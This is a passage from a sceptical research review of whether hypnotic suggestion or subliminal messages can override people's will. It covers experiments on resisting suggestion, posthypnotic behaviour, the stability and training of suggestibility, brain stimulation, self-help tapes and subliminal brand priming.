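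Zahedi and colleagues assume throughout that the participant is willing to cooperate. Their theory explains how someone might go along with a suggestion without feeling that they are doing so, but not how a hypnotist could move the arm of someone who wanted to keep it still.

### Suggestion compared with deliberate effort

If people produce hypnotic responses themselves, a suggestion shouldn't let them do anything they couldn't also do on purpose. Cold control theory predicts this for any response that an intention alone can produce. The word-blindness effect seemed to be a counterexample, because people usually can't stop themselves from reading a word just by deciding to. But earlier experiments had compared the suggestion with no suggestion, and had not asked the same people to produce the effect deliberately.

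Palfi and colleagues made this comparison by having each participant do the Stroop task under three conditions, in random order. In one, a clap activated a posthypnotic suggestion to see the words as meaningless. In another, the experimenter asked participants to imagine the words as gibberish and told them that this was not a hypnotic suggestion. In the remaining condition, participants were told to do neither.

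The first results, from 30 people, went against cold control. The suggestion cut the interference by 34 milliseconds, while the plain request cut it by only 9. The researchers then rewrote the request to make it clearer that people could use the same strategy voluntarily, registered their analysis in advance and tested another 48 highly suggestible people.

| In the registered experiment | No attempt | Suggestion | Plain request |
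|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop interference (milliseconds) | 100 | 72 | 68 |
| Felt control over the words' meaning (0 to 3) | 2.44 | 1.48 | 2.06 |

This time the request worked as well as the suggestion, but people reported less control when responding to the suggestion. They expected both to work equally well, so a difference in expectation can't have hidden a real advantage for either one.

The evidence is less one-sided than this suggests. By the researchers' own statistical measure, the first experiment supported an advantage for the suggestion about as strongly as the second supported no difference. The second deserves more weight because it was larger and the researchers had committed to the analysis beforehand. But participants reported feeling slightly hypnotised while following the plain request, so some may have turned it into a suggestion. People who improved more with one method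 also tended to improve more with the other, which could mean that they used the same strategy for both. However, part of that correlation arises only because the researchers measured both improvements from the same baseline.

If the second result holds up, the same people can do the same thing equally well while feeling more in control of it, so how involuntary a response feels is a poor guide to how much power the suggestion has.

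### People who try to resist

The most direct way to test whether people can resist a suggestion is to ask them to try. P. C. Young did this in 1927. Before inducing hypnosis, he had each person choose one suggestion from a list to resist. In later sessions, they resisted the suggestions they had chosen. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and reported the opposite. Watkins later described a person who could not resist suggestions even when he offered her money to do so.

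Orne, who recounts all three studies, thought the hypnotists' expectations probably explained the disagreement. Subjects in such experiments receive two conflicting instructions from the same authority, one to resist and one to respond. They may follow whichever the hypnotist seems to mean more seriously. Young's subjects could have seen resisting as their task, while Wells believed resistance was impossible and may have made this obvious to his subjects.

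Later experimenters tested this explanation by changing what people believed. According to Zahedi and colleagues, the experimenters asked two groups of highly hypnotisable people to resist suggestions. Before hypnosis, they told the first group that good subjects can resist and the second that good subjects cannot. Only the first group was able to resist.

This is strong evidence against Wells. All of these people were highly hypnotisable, so he could not easily explain the resistance by shallow hypnosis. If the suggestions had been irresistible in themselves, a remark made beforehand would not have let people resist them.

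It is less clear why some people failed to resist. They may have tried as hard as they could, or they may have wanted to be good subjects and pretended convincingly to try. Or they may not have made the effort, like Estabrooks's subjects, who were sure they could have opened their eyes but couldn't be bothered. The experimenters could see only that the response occurred, which all three explanations predict.

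People can resist hypnosis, but a persuader could exploit the belief that resistance is useless. This may be part of what happened to Palle Hardrup. Telling people the truth about hypnosis should help protect them.

### Posthypnotic suggestions when the hypnotist is away

A hypnotist's presence can put pressure on people, who may respond simply to please the hypnotist. Posthypnotic suggestions can remove that pressure. Sheehan and Orne (1968), in *Some comments on the nature of posthypnotic behavior*, write that such suggestions are traditionally said to make a person feel compelled to perform the act, perhaps without knowing why. If so, the compulsion should continue after the hypnotist has left.

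An experiment by Seymour Fisher in 1954 suggested that a hypnotic suggestion doesn't produce its response automatically. Fisher told 13 hypnotised people to scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". After he had formally tested each person, a colleague came in and the three of them chatted, using the word. Nine people who had scratched during the test now stopped. When Fisher hinted that the experiment had started again, seven of the nine went back to scratching.

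Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, thought Fisher's experiment was unfair to hypnosis. His subjects were unlikely to think he wanted them to scratch their ear at the word "psychology" for the rest of their lives, so they might sensibly have assumed that the suggestion ended with the experiment. Orne and colleagues set a clear time limit, telling people that for the next 48 hours their right hand would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment".

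The important test took place in the waiting room. A secretary used the word twice while arranging payment and the next appointment, and once more when the person returned the following day. The researchers tested 17 excellent hypnotic subjects and 14 simulators. The simulators were included to check whether people would suspect that the secretary was part of the experiment. A simulator who did would touch their forehead to keep up the act.

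With the experimenter absent, five of the 17 hypnotised people responded to the secretary on both days, and none of the simulators did. Three simulators responded on the first day only, two of them because they thought someone might be watching. On the second day, no simulator responded to the secretary, but 13 of the 14 responded moments later when the experimenter casually used the word in the corridor. Many of the hypnotised people missed that cue, so the simulators were better at pleasing the experimenter.

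This is good evidence that some people respond to posthypnotic suggestions without meaning to impress anyone, but it has weaknesses. The secretary alone recorded the waiting-room responses, and she knew which group some of the participants were in. With so few participants, the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

It is also poor evidence of compulsion. The researchers chose these 17 people because they were unusually responsive, and the act was very easy, but 12 of them did not respond on both days. Even the most deeply hypnotised people ignored the word when the experimenter was clearly about to cancel the suggestion, so they still seemed to take account of what the situation called for.

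Orne and colleagues didn't compare the suggestion with simply asking people to touch their foreheads. Barnier and McConkey (1998), in *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting*, made that comparison with a more tedious task, posting one card to the experimenter every day. Some highly hypnotisable people received this as a posthypnotic suggestion, and others as an ordinary request. Barnier recalls giving the hypnotised people a stack of 150 postcards.

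In the first experiment, the people who had simply been asked sent more cards than those given the suggestion. In the second, the two groups sent equal numbers. Simulators sent fewer than the hypnotised people, so the hypnotised people were probably doing more than pretending. But the suggestion was no more effective than a simple request, so it gave the hypnotist no extra power over their behaviour.

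In the second experiment, people also sent more cards when the task had a definite end. This fits Orne's criticism of Fisher, because people seem to take an open-ended instruction less seriously. Berrigan, Kurtz and colleagues (1991), in *Durability of "Posthypnotic suggestions" As a function of type of suggestion*, tested people six times over eight weeks and found that their posthypnotic responses declined, at rates that depended on the type of suggestion. This decline is a reason to doubt that a suggestion could reliably trigger an act years later.

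### Feeling no control and having none

Hypnotised people often show in small ways that they are keeping track of reality. Orne notes that someone who has accepted the suggestion that a chair is invisible will still walk around it. If asked, they may sincerely report that nothing is there. Part of their mind evidently registers the chair and guides their movement around it, even though they don't report seeing it.

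People can make the same kind of mistake about their own intentions. According to *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* (2025), people generate their own experiences in response to a hypnotic suggestion, though they may not know it. So if someone sincerely reports having had no control, that is good evidence of how the act felt, but weak evidence about whether they could have stopped. *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* (2026) suggests that the feeling may still strengthen pain relief, because patients are more convinced that a hand is numb when the numbness seems to come by itself.

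Researchers have not settled on one theory. *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability*, a 2024 review, names dissociated control and cold control as the models researchers use most to explain experimental results. The two models disagree about whether the person has really lost control. In the same year, Zahedi and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how suggestions work.

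The older dispute over whether hypnosis is a special state also continues. The psychologist John Kihlstrom argues in Cosmic Pancakes' *JOHN F KIHLSTROM INTERVIEW (PART 2)* that hypnosis alters consciousness. He points out that telling people in an ordinary waking state to forget a list they have just learned isn't very effective, and that trying to suppress a thought tends to make it come back. Amnesia after hypnosis doesn't behave in these ways. If he is right, hypnosis involves more than ordinary effort and a mistaken belief about that effort. But people in an altered state could still be able to refuse.

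The dispute between dissociated control and cold control matters more for the will. If cold control is right, even people's unconscious intentions serve their own goals. The Stroop, forehead and postcard experiments are a weak test of this, because few participants would have objected to what the experimenters wanted. They show that people can do something they are willing to do without feeling that they are doing it.

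## How suggestible people are, and whether it can be changed

For the joystick and Stroop experiments, the researchers chose people who respond strongly to hypnosis. But an input that overrides the will has to work on most people, so it matters how many people respond this strongly and whether a hypnotist can make the others more responsive.

### How the scales work

Most researchers measure hypnotic suggestibility with one of two scales from around 1960, or a close variant. On the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, a hypnotist spends about an hour with one person and scores their responses. The Harvard Group Scale adapts this for groups. Participants hear an induction and twelve suggestions, often from a recording, and then mark in a booklet whether they responded to each one. Each suggestion counts as a pass or a fail, so scores run from 0 to 12.

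In *Taxometric evidence for a dimensional latent structure of hypnotic suggestibility*, Reshetnikov and Terhune (2022) gave the Harvard scale to 584 people, mostly young adults. The average score was 5.75.

| Kind of suggestion | Items on the Harvard scale | Average number passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple movement | Head falls forward, eyes close, hand sinks, hands draw together | 2.92 of 4 |
| Challenge | Cannot lift an arm, part locked fingers, bend a stiff arm, shake the head or open the eyes | 2.29 of 5 |
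| Perception and delayed response | Notices a fly that isn't there; carries out a posthypnotic suggestion | 0.40 of 2 |
| Amnesia | Forgets the session until told to remember | 0.12 of 1 |

Suppose Anna and Ben take the test. Anna's eyes close, her hand sinks and her hands drift towards each other, but she easily pulls her fingers apart, hears no fly and remembers everything. She scores 3. Ben passes all nine movement and challenge items and tries to brush away the fly, but he doesn't respond to the posthypnotic cue and he remembers the session, so he scores 10. Researchers would usually call Anna low and Ben high, though Anna still responded to a quarter of the suggestions.

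These scores are cruder than they look. In *A critical review of standardized measures of hypnotic suggestibility*, Acunzo and Terhune point out that an outstretched arm eventually sinks without any suggestion, and the scale includes no control test to show how soon. People are also especially likely to go along with some items, such as the locked fingers and the stiff arm, just to be polite, so some of Ben's ten points may not reflect suggestibility.

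### How many people score high

*Hypnosis as a Mechanism of Emotion Regulation and Self-Integration* (Gallardo and Chetri, 2026) repeats the usual estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of people are highly hypnotisable, a similar share are low in hypnotisability, and most are in between. Textbooks often draw this distribution as a bell curve.

Zech, Riegel and colleagues (2024), in *HGSHS-5:G*, tested whether suggestibility scores follow a bell curve, using 2,529 sets of scores from 21 studies. In the 15 studies that used the full Harvard scale, 12 per cent of people scored low (0 to 3) and 31 per cent scored high (8 to 11). These figures leave out the amnesia item, which many studies had recorded inconsistently. The scores failed a statistical test for a normal distribution in every study.

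The failed normality test matters less than it sounds, because with a large sample and only twelve possible scores, a distribution will fail if it departs even trivially from a perfect bell curve. When Zech and colleagues combined all the full-scale scores, the graph looked close to normal. More importantly, scores were higher overall than expected and varied between studies, with the share of high scorers ranging from 17 to 48 per cent.

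Results from a five-item version, made up entirely of challenges, varied even more. At a hypnosis meeting, 56 per cent of people scored high, compared with 7 per cent of a group of sports students. Among 276 surgical patients, 42 per cent didn't respond to a single suggestion. Zech and colleagues take this variation as a sign that motivation and setting matter more than they would if suggestibility were a fixed trait. They may be right, but the studies tested different people, and those who go to hypnosis meetings may already be unusually responsive.

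The 31 per cent figure probably overstates how many people can experience the harder phenomena. According to *Hypnosis measured with monitors of anesthetic depth*, only 36 per cent of people who scored high on the Harvard scale also scored high on Form C of the Stanford scale, which has more suggestions about perception and memory. If the same proportion held in Zech's samples, about 11 per cent of those people would score high on both scales, close to the usual estimate.

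Suggestibility seems to vary by degree, like height, rather than dividing people into types, like blood group. An analysis from 1996 suggested that high scorers were a separate type, with minds that work differently from everyone else's. Reshetnikov and Terhune tested the idea again with newer methods, using both what people did and how involuntary it felt, and found a continuum. This makes it harder to dismiss hypnosis as a quirk of a few unusual brains, since most people have a little of whatever Ben has. It doesn't mean that a better hypnotist could make them more suggestible.

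### Whether scores stay the same

Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989), in *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period*, compared the scores of 50 people who took a Stanford scale as students between 1958 and 1962, again in 1970, and a third time in 1985. The first and second scores correlated at .64, the second and third at .82, and the first and third at .71. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to the others, and 0 would mean that early scores didn't help predict later ones. Half of the people changed by no more than one point in 25 years, and the average score didn't change significantly.

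Few psychological measurements are this stable over time. Genes may be part of the reason. *Modification of suggestibility*, from Hypnosis and Suggestion, reports that identical twins have more similar scores than non-identical twins. But a stable score need not reflect a fixed ability, because attitudes can last too. Someone who thought hypnosis was nonsense in 1960 may well have still thought so in 1985, and Piccione and colleagues said their scores could not show why people had stayed the same.

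Studies with shorter gaps have found less stability. In *Is hypnotic suggestibility a stable trait?*, Fassler, Lynn and Knox (2008) tested people twice, with either a live hypnotist or an audiotape. Scores fell significantly the second time, and people became less engaged. Their expectations and subjective experiences together accounted for a sizeable part of the differences in their responses. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 25-year study, because if everyone's score drops by a point, their ranking stays the same.

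It also doesn't mean that suggestibility is mostly expectation. Fassler and colleagues' figure includes subjective experience, which is partly what the suggestions are meant to produce. *The High-Risk Model of Threat Perception* (2025) quotes a 2006 study by Benham and colleagues, which found that expectation left much of people's performance unexplained. Benham's team thought the unexplained part was compatible with an underlying mental ability.

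Rasch and Cordi (2024), in *The influence of experience and modality of presentation (online vs. offline)*, found the same fall in two groups of students. In the first group of 77, those who had initially scored 7 or more dropped from an average of 8.1 to 6.0 after two weeks, while the rest barely changed. The second group of 102 showed the same pattern, and their first and second scores correlated at only .44.

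On the second test, high scorers fell by about two points and low scorers stayed about the same. Luck and boredom are a simpler explanation for this than hypnosis wearing off in the people who are good at it. Some of the first high scores were lucky, and some of the low ones unlucky. Luck doesn't usually repeat, so high scorers should fall a little on a second test and low scorers should rise a little, even if nobody has changed. If boredom also lowered everyone's score by about a point, it would bring the high scorers' drop to about two points and cancel out the low scorers' rise.

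### Whether practice or training can raise them

Wells and Estabrooks both thought that practice and technique could make people more responsive. Rasch and Cordi tested practice by asking some of the first group to listen to a hypnosis recording every night for two weeks. Others did muscle relaxation exercises, and still others did nothing. The students who practised hypnosis scored no higher afterwards than the others. The recording was meant to deepen sleep, and people could fall asleep during it, so the study tested exposure more than coaching. But the result counts against the idea that a hypnotist can wear down people's resistance by repetition.

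The hypnotic induction adds little to people's response to suggestion. Hypnosis and Suggestion reports that in six studies it raised scores by one or two points out of twelve, compared with giving the same suggestions without an induction. But in his Cosmic Pancakes interview, Kihlstrom points out that this is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. He also cites a study in which waking and hypnotic scores correlated at .79, which means that the people who respond to suggestions under hypnosis are mostly those who would respond without it.

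A hypnotist can raise people's suggestibility scores somewhat by changing what they expect. In 1989 Wickless and Kirsch told people they would see colours and hear sounds change, then secretly changed the lighting with coloured bulbs and the sound with a tape recorder. People who believed they had already responded once became more responsive on a later test, and the improvement remained after the experimenters revealed the trick. Telling people that a personality test had shown them to be good subjects had no effect. A dishonest persuader could use the same trick, but it would only make people better at having experiences they were willing to have.

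The most ambitious attempt to make people more suggestible is the Carleton Skills Training Programme, published by Gorassini and Spanos in 1986. In about 75 minutes, it encourages people to want to respond, teaches them to become absorbed in what they imagine, and tells them not to wait for a response to happen. If the suggestion is that an arm will rise, the programme tells them to raise it while imagining that it is rising by itself. According to Hypnosis and Suggestion, at least ten laboratories have studied the programme, and commonly half or more of the people with low suggestibility scores beforehand had high scores afterwards.

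Critics think that the training mostly teaches people to comply, which would make the figure of half less remarkable. *Modifying Hypnotizability* (Gearan, Schoenberger and Kirsch, 1995) says that the original programme included instructions for physically carrying out the response. A person who has just heard those instructions may raise an arm on the test without feeling that anything unusual has happened. Bates and Brigham found in 1990 that trained people did more of what the hypnotist suggested but didn't report stronger experiences.

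The programme's defenders reply that many trained people describe the same experiences as people who were responsive all along. They also say that the effects of training carry over to unpractised suggestions and last at least four months. Bertrand and colleagues found higher scores on several scales two and three weeks after training. The dispute is hard to settle because people who learn how a good subject behaves also learn which experiences a good subject reports.

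Neither answer gives a hypnotist much power over an unwilling person, and Wells needed a technique that worked whatever the subject wanted. If the critics are right, the training makes people more willing to comply in a test where nothing is at stake. If the defenders are right, people learn to produce the experiences themselves through deliberate effort, after more than an hour of willing practice.

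### Stimulating the brain

In 2024 researchers at Stanford reported that they had raised suggestibility by stimulating the brain. They recruited 80 people with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and excluded anyone who was already highly hypnotisable. Half of the patients received 800 magnetic pulses to the left side of the front of the brain, in two 46-second bursts (Bai, 2024, *Scientists use high-tech brain stimulation to make people more hypnotizable*). The researchers used brain scans to choose the exact spot for each person. The other half had a sham treatment that looked and felt the same, and neither the patients nor the clinicians who tested them knew which treatment each patient had received.

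Patients who received the real pulses scored about one point higher on a ten-point scale immediately afterwards. The difference from the sham group was small (effect size *r* = 0.25) and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The before-and-after change within the treated group was larger (*r* = 0.52), but some or all of that change may have come from taking the test twice. An hour later the two groups no longer differed. They also didn't differ in how deeply hypnotised they felt, but the researchers asked about this only after the effect had probably worn off.

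Nolan Williams, one of the senior researchers, told Bai that they had "finally cracked the code" on changing a trait people had been trying to change for a century. The increase was one point and lasted less than an hour, which is a modest start. An earlier experiment had also raised responsiveness by stimulating the left side of the brain, but Coltheart and colleagues tried to repeat it and found an effect only on the right. The Stanford result also needs to be replicated.

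If the finding holds up, it shows that suggestibility depends on a physical process that other people can alter. But the researchers needed a scanner, a magnet held against the head and a patient who sat still. As in the rat experiments, words, sounds and images were not enough. Drugs can also raise suggestibility, but someone would have to get the target to take them. In the experiments that Hypnosis and Suggestion lists, cannabis raised scores by about 23 per cent and mescaline by about 13 per cent.

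### What a high score predicts

Most of the evidence suggests that a score of 10 would not mean Ben is gullible, or that an advertiser or interrogator could easily persuade him.

People who score high on suggestibility tests tend to get more pain relief from hypnosis. *The effectiveness of hypnosis for pain relief* (Thompson, Terhune and colleagues, 2019) combined 85 controlled experiments and found that hypnosis reduced pain by 42 per cent in highly suggestible people and 29 per cent in moderately suggestible people. Low scorers got little benefit. The link is much weaker outside the laboratory. *The impact of hypnotic suggestibility in clinical care settings*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, found a correlation of .24 between suggestibility and the results of treatment, so suggestibility accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in patients' results. *Hypnotic suggestibility as a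 moderator of treatment response* (2026) found no clear evidence that, among people with mild to moderate depression, the more suggestible improved more with group hypnosis.

Hypnotic suggestibility seems to have little to do with how much pain relief people get from a placebo, even though placebos also work through what people believe. In *Direct verbal suggestibility as a predictor of placebo hypoalgesia*, 57 people got moderate relief from a placebo, but the correlation between their relief and their hypnotic suggestibility was only .11, which could easily be chance. *Hypnotic susceptibility modulates brain activity related to experimental placebo analgesia* also found no link between suggestibility and the overall strength of the placebo effect. The International Society of Hypnosis concludes from earlier studies that any correlation is modest at most.

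Police interviewers worry about interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to accept what a leading question implies and to change an answer under pressure. Psychologists measure it with the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. According to *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* (2026), the tester counts how often a person gives in to misleading questions, then criticises the person's answers and counts how many change. A later extension tests the person's memory after a week to see whether it now includes the misleading details.

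This kind of suggestibility may have serious consequences. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (2026) describes an experiment in which a laboratory assistant took people's body measurements professionally. A caller posing as the supervisor then asked them leading questions that implied misconduct. People who gave in to these questions said they were more likely to sign a false complaint that would get the assistant fired. However, the experimenters had classified them as suggestible based on their answers about the same assistant, so the result partly shows that people who accept an accusation are more willing to sign it.

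These results aren't evidence about hypnosis. Kihlstrom lists interrogative suggestibility, placebo response and ordinary social compliance as separate kinds of suggestibility, and says hypnosis isn't related to all of them. Psychologists who measured conformity, interrogative suggestibility, placebo response, persuadability and hypnotic suggestibility together found no common factor behind them. We therefore can't infer from someone's Harvard score how prone they are to false memories after leading questions.

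One experiment on conformity found that more hypnotisable people were more likely to go along with a group's wrong answers about the length of a line, but it had only ten participants. The Sydney simulators are better evidence about obedience to authority. Hypnosis didn't work on them and they still completed every task, so a person can score close to zero on hypnotisability and still obey a scientist.

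As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a study of whether hypnotic suggestibility predicts who gives in to a chatbot. Such a study would be cheap. Rasch and Cordi found that people score about the same on the Harvard scale over a video call as they do in person, so researchers could test several hundred people online and later have them talk to a persuasive chatbot. A strong correlation would be surprising, because hypnotic suggestibility is only weakly linked to other kinds of influence.

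### What "reliably" can mean

An input could be reliable in the sense that it works on nearly everyone, or that it works every time on a particular person. Hypnosis does quite well by the first standard when the suggestion is easy, but the suggestions a would-be controller would most want to use fail on most people. People in Reshetnikov and Terhune's study passed almost three-quarters of the simple movement items, but fewer than half of the challenges, a fifth of the items on perception and delayed response, and an eighth of the amnesia items.

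The standard scales can't test the second kind of reliability, because they include each suggestion only once. Acunzo and Terhune report data from a rarely used scale on which people received a posthypnotic suggestion to say a particular word whenever they noticed one of seven cues. Sixty-four per cent never responded, 11 per cent responded once, 13 per cent two to four times, and 12 per cent five times or more. Of those who responded at all, only about a third responded to at least five of the seven cues, even though they had no reason to object to saying a word.

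The stability of the trait helps a hypnotist who can choose among people. Someone who scores high this year will probably still score fairly high in ten years, so the hypnotist can find high scorers and come back to them. But a hypnotist who needs one particular person, such as the only clerk with the key to a safe, has to work with that person's score.

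## Tests of subliminal messages

The reputation of subliminal messages began with made-up sales figures. They seem more dangerous than hypnosis because a hidden message would not need the responsive, cooperative person that a hypnotist needs.

### Vicary's popcorn

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, announced at a press conference that he had influenced cinema audiences without their knowledge. For six weeks that summer, he said, he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen of a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, during showings of *Picnic*. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, the messages appeared for three milliseconds every five seconds. Vicary claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 57.7 per cent and cola sales by 18.1 per cent.

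It was a publicity hoax. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, date its exposure to 1962 at the latest, but the story survived as a modern legend. It also affected legislation in several states, according to Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*

Experts continued to disagree for decades about whether subliminal messages work. At a US House committee hearing in the 1980s, a government media official said that scientists had considerable doubts about subliminal techniques, while three other witnesses cited studies in which the techniques had worked. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, found nine leading reviews. Five concluded that subliminal advertising was ineffective, and four concluded the opposite.

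People also worried about messages recorded backwards on rock albums. In 1983 legislators in Arkansas, Texas and Canada considered banning or labelling such records. They dropped the idea after the press reported that professors had found no satanic messages in the music.

A few years later, two young men in Nevada shot themselves after listening to the band Judas Priest, and their families blamed hidden messages on a record. The judge ruled for the band in 1990. He found that the record did contain hidden messages but that the band hadn't put them there on purpose, which left open whether they could have had any effect. Many people had heard the same record and come to no harm, so even if the messages had an effect, they affected only a small minority of listeners.

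Skeptical Inquirer (1999) reported that research had convincingly shown several subliminal methods to be useless, including backward messages, self-help tapes, and words hidden in pictures, such as "sex" airbrushed onto ice cubes. It treated words flashed on a screen separately because the laboratory evidence for them was much better.

### A month of self-help tapes

Subliminal self-help tapes had the most careful test. They were a multimillion-dollar business, and buyers believed that suggestions too faint to hear would improve them. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) recruited 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem and had them use commercial tapes for a month, as the manufacturers recommended.

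The researchers varied the tapes' labels and contents independently. Suppose Carla wants a better memory and takes home a tape labelled "memory". It may contain either memory or self-esteem messages, and neither Carla nor the person who tests her knows which. What improves should depend on the tape's contents if the hidden messages work, and on its label if only Carla's belief matters.

After a month, neither kind of tape had produced the effect its makers claimed. Scores for both memory and self-esteem had risen somewhat, whichever tape participants had used. Greenwald and colleagues called this a general placebo effect, though practice at the tests may also have helped. More than a third of the participants had the illusion of improving in the specific way the label promised.

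Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says* describes similar findings from Anthony Pratkanis, a member of the same team. Listening to the tapes made no difference on any of 14 tests. But volunteers with "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as those with "memory" tapes to say that their self-esteem had improved. A defender of the tapes told the newspaper that most people who use them feel they work. That is probably true, but the experiments show how people can feel this way even when the tapes do nothing.

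The tests favored the tapes, because the listeners wanted them to work and played them for weeks. If a month of hidden messages can't give people something they want, it seems unlikely to make them do something they object to. The result is weaker evidence about words flashed on a screen, because speech that nobody can make out may be too faint for the brain to process at all.

### What a hidden word can do

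Hidden words on a screen have an effect. In 1983 Anthony Marcel reported that people processed the word "dog" faster after a hidden "cat" than after a hidden "book". According to *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009), other researchers repeated the result, but a critical review in 1986 pointed out that many of them had not properly checked whether participants could see the hidden words. Better methods in the 1990s removed most of these doubts.

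Anthony Greenwald, the psychologist who had found the tapes useless, developed one of the better methods. He got a reliable effect by making people respond under time pressure and leaving no more than a tenth of a second between the hidden word and the visible one. The University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) quotes him calling unconscious thought "a pretty dumb but fast processor".

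In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press one key for numbers below 5 and another for numbers above it. People responded to a visible 3 faster after a hidden 1, which called for the same key, than after a hidden 8, which called for the other. Brain scans showed that the hidden numbers also produced activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement, so a stimulus that nobody saw had started to prepare a hand movement. No other masked-priming experiment comes closer to controlling a person's actions from outside. But a hidden 1 had this effect only because the experimenters had openly told participants which key to press for small numbers, and the participants already intended to press it.

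The hidden numbers may also have affected responses without people processing their meaning. In 2001 Markus Damian found that the effect disappeared when the hidden items were never shown visibly as well. People may have learned to connect a particular shape with a particular key. Van den Bussche and colleagues combined published and unpublished studies and found priming even where this explanation could not fully account for it. People do seem to process some of the hidden items' meaning, although the effects are larger when they can learn such connections.

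The effects are usually gone within a few hundred milliseconds, which would make them useless to an advertiser. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, found an exception. They flashed familiar logos for 17 milliseconds, at the edge of what people can see, then showed a string of letters and asked whether it was a word. The McDonald's logo helped people recognise "MCDONALD'S" faster, compared with an unrelated brand name. Averaged over all five logos, this advantage was 55 milliseconds when the word came a third of a second after the logo, and 26 milliseconds when it came five seconds after. For words only associated with the logo, such as "HAMBURGER", the advantage was 21 milliseconds at the shortest delay and too small to detect reliably at longer ones.

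These experiments show that the brain processes some things people don't notice, and that this can speed up recognition of a name by a fortieth of a second. The evidence that such processing can change a choice, such as whether to buy a hamburger, is much weaker.

### Iced tea for thirsty people

Vicary himself suggested in 1958 that a hidden message would work only on people with a matching need. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002) found some support for this in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*. Hidden words about thirst changed behaviour and made an advertisement more persuasive, but only for people who were already thirsty.

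In the best-known test, reported in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each time, while people did a visual detection task. A control group saw "Npeic Tol", a meaningless string of the same letters. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice (an iced tea) and a common mineral water. In a second experiment, the researchers gave half of the participants a salty sweet to make them thirsty. In both experiments, the hidden name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty.

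Bermeitinger and colleagues thought 23 milliseconds was rather long, because some people can identify words shown for only 17. Karremans and colleagues had also checked whether the name was visible by testing a different set of people. Bermeitinger's team therefore ran a stricter experiment. Participants played a computer game while one of two invented logos for dextrose pills flashed up for 10 milliseconds at a time. Between rounds they could eat pills from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. Tired players ate more pills from the bowl marked with the logo they had been shown, and players who weren't tired showed no such preference. The experimenters measured what people ate, which is better evidence than what people say they would like to drink, but the analysis included only 61 people.

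Later experiments found limits to the effect. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015) ran three, reported in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*. In the first, a hidden brand name made thirsty people more inclined to buy the drink. In the second, it affected which brand thirsty people chose in a simulated shop. The third used the same design but put 15 minutes between the hidden name and the choice, and the effect disappeared. An advertiser would therefore have to reach thirsty people just before they chose a drink.

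A warning can also protect people from subliminal messages. *Warning* (2013) reports two experiments in which some participants were told that they would be exposed to subliminal advertisements, or that they just had been. Both kinds of warning weakened the effect of the hidden brand name. The later warning could not have made anyone less sensitive to the flashes, which were already over, so people seem to have corrected for an influence they had never seen. This result supports sceptics about override, because the argument for hidden messages was that nobody can resist what they cannot notice.

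*Who does Red Bull give wings to?* tested the hidden words "Red Bull" in an online experiment. People exposed to them rated their desire to drink Red Bull at 3.41 on average, against 2.57 for people exposed to "Lde Ublr". The difference is small (*r* = 0.19), and the researchers couldn't control how long the words stayed on each participant's screen, so some people may have seen more than they reported.

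The most discouraging result comes from two experiments that Huestegge presented at a conference in 2024. The first compared thirsty and less thirsty participants, 230 in all, and some of its results suggested that a hidden brand name had influenced their choices. The second made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, which should have made an effect most likely, but the hidden name had no effect on what they chose. Huestegge's account is only a conference abstract without full statistics, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it fits an old pattern. In 1994 Brannon and Brock described research on subliminal persuasion as a play in three acts: somebody observes an effect in the field, somebody else demonstrates it in the laboratory, and then nobody can reproduce it.

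The effect on thirsty people may be real but fragile, or it may be a chance result from small studies. Either way, it doesn't override anyone's will, because thirsty people are already willing to drink. None of these experimenters tried to make people drink something they disliked, and the effect did not appear in people who weren't thirsty.

### What a small effect looks like

Trappey combined 23 results from nine articles to test whether subliminal advertising affects choices. The studies covered flashed brand names and images hidden in printed advertisements. He had to leave out Vicary's cinema test because it had no usable statistics.

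He measured each effect by *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Across all 23 results, *d* was 0.0045, practically zero. He then removed two results from a study of hidden sexual images because they differed too much from the rest. In both, people had liked the doctored advertisement less. Without these two results, *d* rose to 0.1173.

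A *d* of that size is easier to picture as a share of people. For two groups of equal size, it converts to a correlation:

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4) = 0.1173 / 2.003 ≈ 0.0585

Suppose that 100 people get the hidden message, another 100 don't, and half of the 200 choose the target brand. A correlation of 0.0585 then means a gap of about six percentage points between the groups. About 53 of the people who got the message choose the brand and 47 choose something else, while about 47 of those who didn't get it choose the brand.

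An advertiser would be delighted with six extra customers in a hundred, and Trappey notes that the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack is even smaller, at 0.03. A single cue this weak leaves most people doing what they would have done anyway, though whether many could add up to a stronger effect is a separate question.

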